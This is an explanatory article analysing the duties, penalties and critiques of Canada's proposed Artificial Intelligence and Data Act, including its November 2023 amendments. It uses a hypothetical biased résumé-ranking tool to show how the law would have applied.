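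Scassa identified two constraints that help explain the overlap: AI is used across many sectors, and Canada's constitution divides power over those sectors between Ottawa and the provinces. Scassa also noted that the government had neither created an independent AI regulator nor given the work to an existing one. Under AIDA, a minister whose job included promoting the AI industry would have judged questions of discrimination that human rights bodies had handled for decades.

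The government's answer, given by the industry department in the companion document, was that human rights commissions offer redress, but individuals subject to AI bias "may never be aware that it has occurred", so they can't complain about it. This is a strong argument for checking systems beforehand, since none of the Black women in the bank example could discover the 40% approval rate from her own refusal letter.

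It is a weaker argument for giving the work to the industry minister. As Sookman pointed out in his post, the Commission can start a complaint itself if it has reasonable grounds. It has difficulty getting the evidence, and Sookman acknowledged that it lacked some of AIDA's tools for gathering information and making businesses report on themselves. Parliament could have given the Commission those tools.

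Jurisdiction is a bigger problem for Sookman's proposal. The Canadian Human Rights Act covers federally regulated businesses such as banks and airlines, while most employers and landlords come under provincial human rights law. A stronger federal commission could not have helped someone rejected by an Ontario shop that used a biased hiring tool. AIDA could have applied to the company that sold the tool across provincial borders, if the tool was high-impact.

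The bill provided one link between the two systems. Section 26 would have allowed, but not required, the minister to pass information to the Canadian Human Rights Commission if there were reasonable grounds to believe that a business had broken, or was likely to break, the law the commission enforces. The section also covered provincial bodies with similar functions, although Sookman's post stated that provincial commissions were left out.

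Canada has since adopted neither arrangement. As of April 2026, Parliament had not amended the Canadian Human Rights Act since August 2024. An industry department official told a Senate committee that the government is paying close attention to AI's potential to cause or amplify discrimination.

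## What would businesses have had to do about these risks?

AIDA's main duties were in sections 7 to 12. Suppose a Toronto company develops a tool that ranks job applicants by their résumés, and a national retailer buys it, chooses a cut-off score and uses it on its own applicants. The developer would clearly have been responsible for the tool. The retailer probably would have been too, since the federal industry department's companion document described managing a system's operations as supervising it in use, for example by starting and stopping it or adjusting its settings.

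### One hiring tool, six duties

Under section 7, both companies would first have had to assess whether the tool was high-impact. This duty applied to every AI system within the Act's scope. A company that decided its system was not high-impact had to record its reasons, but had none of the duties in sections 8, 9, 11 and 12. Cabinet had yet to set the criteria, but the department had listed systems that screen people for jobs or credit among those of interest, so the hiring tool would very likely have qualified as high-impact.

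The most important duty, in section 8, was to establish measures to "identify, assess and mitigate" the risks of harm or biased output from the tool's use. The developer might have checked whether its training data reflected years of hiring mostly men, compared the scores of similarly qualified women and men, and warned customers not to use the tool for jobs it had not been tested on. The retailer might have followed that warning and had a recruiter read a sample of the low-scoring résumés. According to the department, a company running someone else's system would have been liable for harm only if it had failed in its own duties, so the retailer would probably not have been liable for a defect that only the developer could have found.

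Section 9 would have required both companies to monitor whether their staff followed these measures and whether the measures worked. The retailer, for example, would have had to check that its recruiter was still reading the low-scoring résumés. If good candidates lost out even though the recruiter read them all, the retailer would have needed a better measure.

Both companies would have had to keep records under section 10 and publish a plain-language description of the tool under section 11. The developer would have had to explain how it intended customers to use the tool, and the retailer how it was using the tool. Each would also have had to describe the tool's output and its own mitigation measures. A rejected applicant could have learned from these descriptions that software had ranked her and what the retailer did about bias, but not how many women the tool had marked down, unless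 regulations required more.

Section 12 would have required both companies to notify the minister as soon as feasible if use of the tool resulted, or was likely to result, in "material harm".

### Which risk triggered which provision

Biased output counted for some of these provisions but not for others, as the tabled text on Digital Policy Alert shows:

| Provision | Harm | Biased output | What it took |
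|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to reduce risks (s. 8) | Yes | Yes | Any risk from a high-impact system |
| Duty to notify the minister (s. 12) | Yes | No | Material harm, actual or likely |
| Order to hand over detailed records (s. 14) | Yes | Yes | Reasonable grounds to believe that either could result |
| Order to stop using a system (s. 17) | Yes | No | Reasonable grounds to believe there was a serious risk of imminent harm |
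| Criminal offence (s. 39) | Yes | No | Serious physical or psychological harm, substantial property damage, or substantial economic loss through fraud |

The Act did not define "material harm" or "serious harm", as the Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* points out. Cabinet was to define "material harm" by regulation.

Suppose the hiring tool ranks women lower, but the retailer interviews everyone anyway and no one loses a job. The rankings would still have been biased output, so both companies would have had to reduce the risk. The minister could have demanded their records. With reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken its duties, the minister could also have ordered an audit at the company's expense and then told it to fix what the audit found. But neither company would have had to report the bias, and the minister could not have used section 17 to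 stop the tool.

The minister would therefore have needed another way to find out about the bias. Scassa noted that AIDA had no process for individuals or groups to file complaints, and that the minister generally needed reasonable grounds before acting. Section 13 let the minister demand a company's general records without such grounds, but those records might not have revealed the bias.

A biased hiring tool usually deprives people of jobs, even if no one can prove who lost one. Suppose 500 women and 500 equally qualified men apply for 50 jobs. A fair tool would select about 25 women, but this one selects 15, so about ten women lose a job and its wages. Section 12 did not require anyone to name them, so the companies would have had to notify the minister if cabinet's definition of "material" covered a lost job. The gap in the Act was therefore smaller than it appears in the table, though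 its size depended on a regulation that no one had written.

Section 39 would rarely have applied to the hiring tool. It covered economic loss only if someone made a system available intending to defraud the public. It also applied only to supplying a system, so a retailer that used one would not have committed the offence. For other products, it was broader than the rest of the Act because it covered all AI systems, not just high-impact ones. A company would have committed the offence if it sold a system knowing that it was likely to injure people seriously, or being reckless about that risk, and the injuries followed.

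### Fines, and a defence for careful companies

Breaking any of the duties in sections 7 to 12 would have been an offence. In the more serious type of prosecution, a company would have faced a fine of up to $10 million or 3% of its global revenue in the previous year, whichever was greater. The maximum would have been $10 million for a company with revenue of $200 million, and $60 million for one with revenue of $2 billion. For less serious cases, the limits would have been $5 million and 2%.

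The section 39 offence carried a maximum fine of $25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever was greater. The larger company could have been fined up to $100 million. Individuals could have gone to prison for up to five years less a day.

A company charged with breaking its duties could defend itself by showing that it had exercised "due diligence" to prevent the offence. Section 8 also required companies to take measures against bias, but it did not require unbiased results. If the developer's tool discriminated because of a flaw that proper testing had missed, the developer would probably have committed no offence. This is fair to the developer, but it means that the large fines were for carelessness more than for discrimination.

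AIDA also provided for administrative monetary penalties, which a regulator can impose without a criminal trial. They would have suited most breaches better than prosecution, but the Act left nearly all the details to cabinet, including the amounts, the breaches covered and any right of appeal. The department planned to introduce the penalties only once the system had "sufficiently matured", and to concentrate on education and voluntary compliance in the early years. Until then, the government could have acted against an uncooperative company only through ministerial orders, which the Federal Court could enforce, or prosecution, which the department expected to reserve for serious cases.

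### A "regulatory blank cheque"

Sections 7 to 10 and section 12 required businesses to act "in accordance with the regulations". In the House, the Green MP Elizabeth May called the definition of a high-impact system a tautology, because it meant a system that met criteria in regulations that did not exist. "When will we know what the bill means?" she asked, according to openparliament.ca. The department's timetable allowed at least two years for the regulations after the bill passed.

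Scassa called the bill "almost a regulatory blank cheque". The government had described its approach as "agile", a term from software development. Scassa replied that agile regulation needs a regulator that experiments, measures the results and adapts, whereas AIDA merely moved the rules from the statute into regulations. There was also a risk that key parts would never take effect. Canada's 2010 anti-spam law gave people a right to sue, but Scassa found that this right was still not in force 12 years later because the government had not drafted the regulations.

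That risk was greatest for the administrative penalties, which could not have existed without regulations. Section 8 at least stated a duty that a business could understand, but our retailer could not have known how many résumés to test or how large a gap between women and men required action.

The Dais, a Toronto policy institute, suggested a compromise in its *Submission on the Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*. Parliament would put a minimum list of high-impact systems and the factors for deciding what else to cover in the Act, and cabinet could add to the list by regulation. The November 2023 amendments took much the same approach.

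### What the November 2023 amendments would have changed

The amendments would have listed seven classes of high-impact use:

- employment decisions, such as hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal
- decisions about who receives a service, at what price and in what order
- the use of biometric data to identify people or to assess their behaviour or state of mind
- the moderation and ranking of content on online platforms
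- health care and emergency services, except medical devices
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the people before them
- police work

A system would have been high-impact if at least one of its intended uses could reasonably be said to fall within a listed class. A witness told INDU that the list covered systems "used in a high-impact context", not high-impact systems as such (reproduced on openparliament.ca). The same software might be high-impact when it ranks job applicants but not when it sorts warehouse stock. Self-driving systems were not on the list, although the department had earlier named them as capable of causing direct physical harm.

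In *Analyzing AIDA 2.0*, Sookman (2023) objected that a listed use counted as high-impact even if it carried no risk of harm, and that the employment class could include almost any AI tool an employer uses. His objection was reasonable, because the class covered "training" and so could have included software that recommends courses to staff. He also noted that regulations would still have set all the key obligations.

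The amendments replaced the single category of "person responsible" with separate duties for each business in the supply chain. Suppose our Toronto developer builds its tool on another company's model. Under the text that Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada sent to INDU, the model company would have had to take measures concerning its training data and biased output, and supply a "model card" describing the model. The department's guide said the duty on biased output also covered harm, but the amendment mentioned only biased output. The omission is odd, because a flawed model can make a triage tool miss a heart attack just as it can make a hiring tool mark down women. The business that supplied the finished system would still have had to address the risk of harm.

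*Bill C-27* (2023), by the law firm Fasken, pointed out another possible gap. The new definition of an AI system referred to "a model" instead of the defined term "machine learning model", so some models might have remained unregulated.

The Toronto developer, as supplier of the finished tool, would have had the most to do before release. It would have had to assess the effects of any reasonably foreseeable use, reduce the risks of harm and biased output, and test whether its measures worked. It would also have needed to show that the tool was reliable, include features for human oversight and write a manual. If it later changed the tool in a way that altered those risks, the law would have treated the result as a new system, and the developer would have had to repeat these steps.

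The retailer would have had to take its own measures against these risks and test them, have people oversee the tool, and let "users" give feedback. It is unclear whether a rejected applicant would have counted as a user. The retailer would still have had to publish a description of the tool, but the developer would have had to give its manual only to the businesses running the tool. In this respect, the public would have learned less than under the 2022 text.

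The amendments also introduced duties for "general-purpose" systems, such as chatbots that can write, translate and answer questions. Before release, a supplier would have had to assess foreseeable adverse impacts, test its safeguards and make its best efforts to ensure that people could recognise AI-generated output. A qualified third party would also have had to check the supplier's compliance, a step the amendments did not require for hiring tools. A supplier that also intended its chatbot for hiring would have owed both sets of duties. If a recruiter pasted résumés into a chatbot whose maker had not intended that use, it is less clear whether the chatbot would have been high-impact, because the definition did not specify whose intention counted.

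### Stronger action, but only for serious harm

If the retailer had reasonable grounds to suspect that the tool had caused "serious harm", or that its safeguards could not prevent such harm, it would have had to investigate. If the suspicion proved correct, it would have had to report to the AI and Data Commissioner and stop using the tool until it had fixed the problem. The department gave death and bodily harm as examples of serious harm and said that near misses would count.

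This was a much stronger response than notifying the minister, but it required more serious harm. The 2022 duty to report "material" harm would no longer have applied. A retailer whose tool had caused ten women to lose out on a job might have had nothing to report, and biased output alone would still not have required a report.

The amendments would also have narrowed the minister's emergency power. Under the 2022 text, the minister could stop a system that posed "a serious risk of imminent harm", which on a literal reading included a high chance of lost wages. The amendments changed this to "a risk of imminent and serious harm", so the harm itself had to be serious.

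On the other hand, the amendments would have given the minister a better way to deal with bias. After an audit, the minister could have ordered a company to withdraw a system if nothing could make it comply with the Act. Because this power did not depend on harm, the minister could have used it against a hiring tool whose bias nobody could fix. The commissioner could also have audited companies directly, entering their premises and testing their systems. The penalties would have stayed the same.

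### Should the duties have covered every system?

LEAF wanted to remove the high-impact threshold. Kim and Thomasen argued that it gave companies a reason to describe their systems as less "impactful" to escape regulation. They added that any system used on people can cause harm or bias in some setting, and that many recorded cases of bias arose in settings the developer had not anticipated. They would have put every system under some oversight, with lighter requirements for simple or low-risk ones, such as software that monitors industrial machinery. Thomasen told INDU that a single, high threshold undermined the flexibility the government wanted (reproduced on openparliament.ca).

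The government kept the threshold and said in its guide to the amendments that obligations would scale with risk, so a low-risk use within a class would need "correspondingly minimal mitigation effort". That reasonably answers Sookman's worry about harmless HR software, but not LEAF's worry about systems outside the classes. For example, a company might sell software for summarising customers' phone calls, and an employer might use the summaries to decide whom to dismiss. If only the seller's intended use counted, the software would not have been high-impact.

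The amendments would have reduced the incentive to play down a system's impact. The commissioner could have asked for a company's assessment of whether its system was high-impact and would have had to reply with reasons for agreeing or disagreeing. Businesses would also have had separate duties for general-purpose systems, and would usually have had to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system they might mistake for a human. LEAF's approach would have covered more unexpected cases, but it would have meant more work for many businesses whose systems had few problems. A bakery that predicts demand from its customers' purchases, for example, would have had to do at least some paperwork.

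Kim and Thomasen also asked for an "equity and privacy audit" before anyone used, sold or supplied an AI system, and wanted the results made public. They pointed out that section 8 did not explicitly require an assessment beforehand, and that even people who discover harm may fear reprisal or lack the means to pursue a remedy. The government's amendments would have required assessment and testing before release, but not publication of the results.

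Published audit results might have shown the rejected applicant that the tool selected 15 women where a fair one would have selected 25. That would have been much more useful to her than a statement that the developer takes measures against bias. Publication would also have let researchers and journalists compare competing tools.

LEAF's draft wording was weaker than the idea behind it, because it did not require an independent auditor and left the contents of the audit to regulations. It also added the audit results to the supplier's public description but not to the operator's, so the public might have seen how the tool performed in the developer's tests but not at the retailer. An audit before release would also have missed some of the problems that Thomasen called unforeseeable, so the duty to keep monitoring mattered too.

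### How much discrimination is acceptable?

Scassa had a more basic objection to the duty to "mitigate" risks. Drawing again on Kaminski, she argued that treating discrimination as a risk makes it an expected result of innovation, to be reduced but not necessarily prevented. She wrote that this approach signalled that harm and biased output were "acceptable costs", at least below AIDA's undefined threshold of high impact.

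Section 8 required companies only to reduce the risks of harm and biased output, and the Act did not say by how much. For harm, a duty like this is hard to avoid. A triage tool that saves many lives will still make some mistakes, and a law that allowed none would keep it out of hospitals. The duty is harder to defend for biased output, which was unjustified by definition.

AIDA set no level of bias that would by itself have required a company to abandon a product, though human rights law would still have applied. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, bans some AI systems, including most that infer workers' emotions from biometric data. Under the November 2023 amendments, a Canadian employer could have used such a system if both the employer and the supplier had met the duties for high-impact systems.
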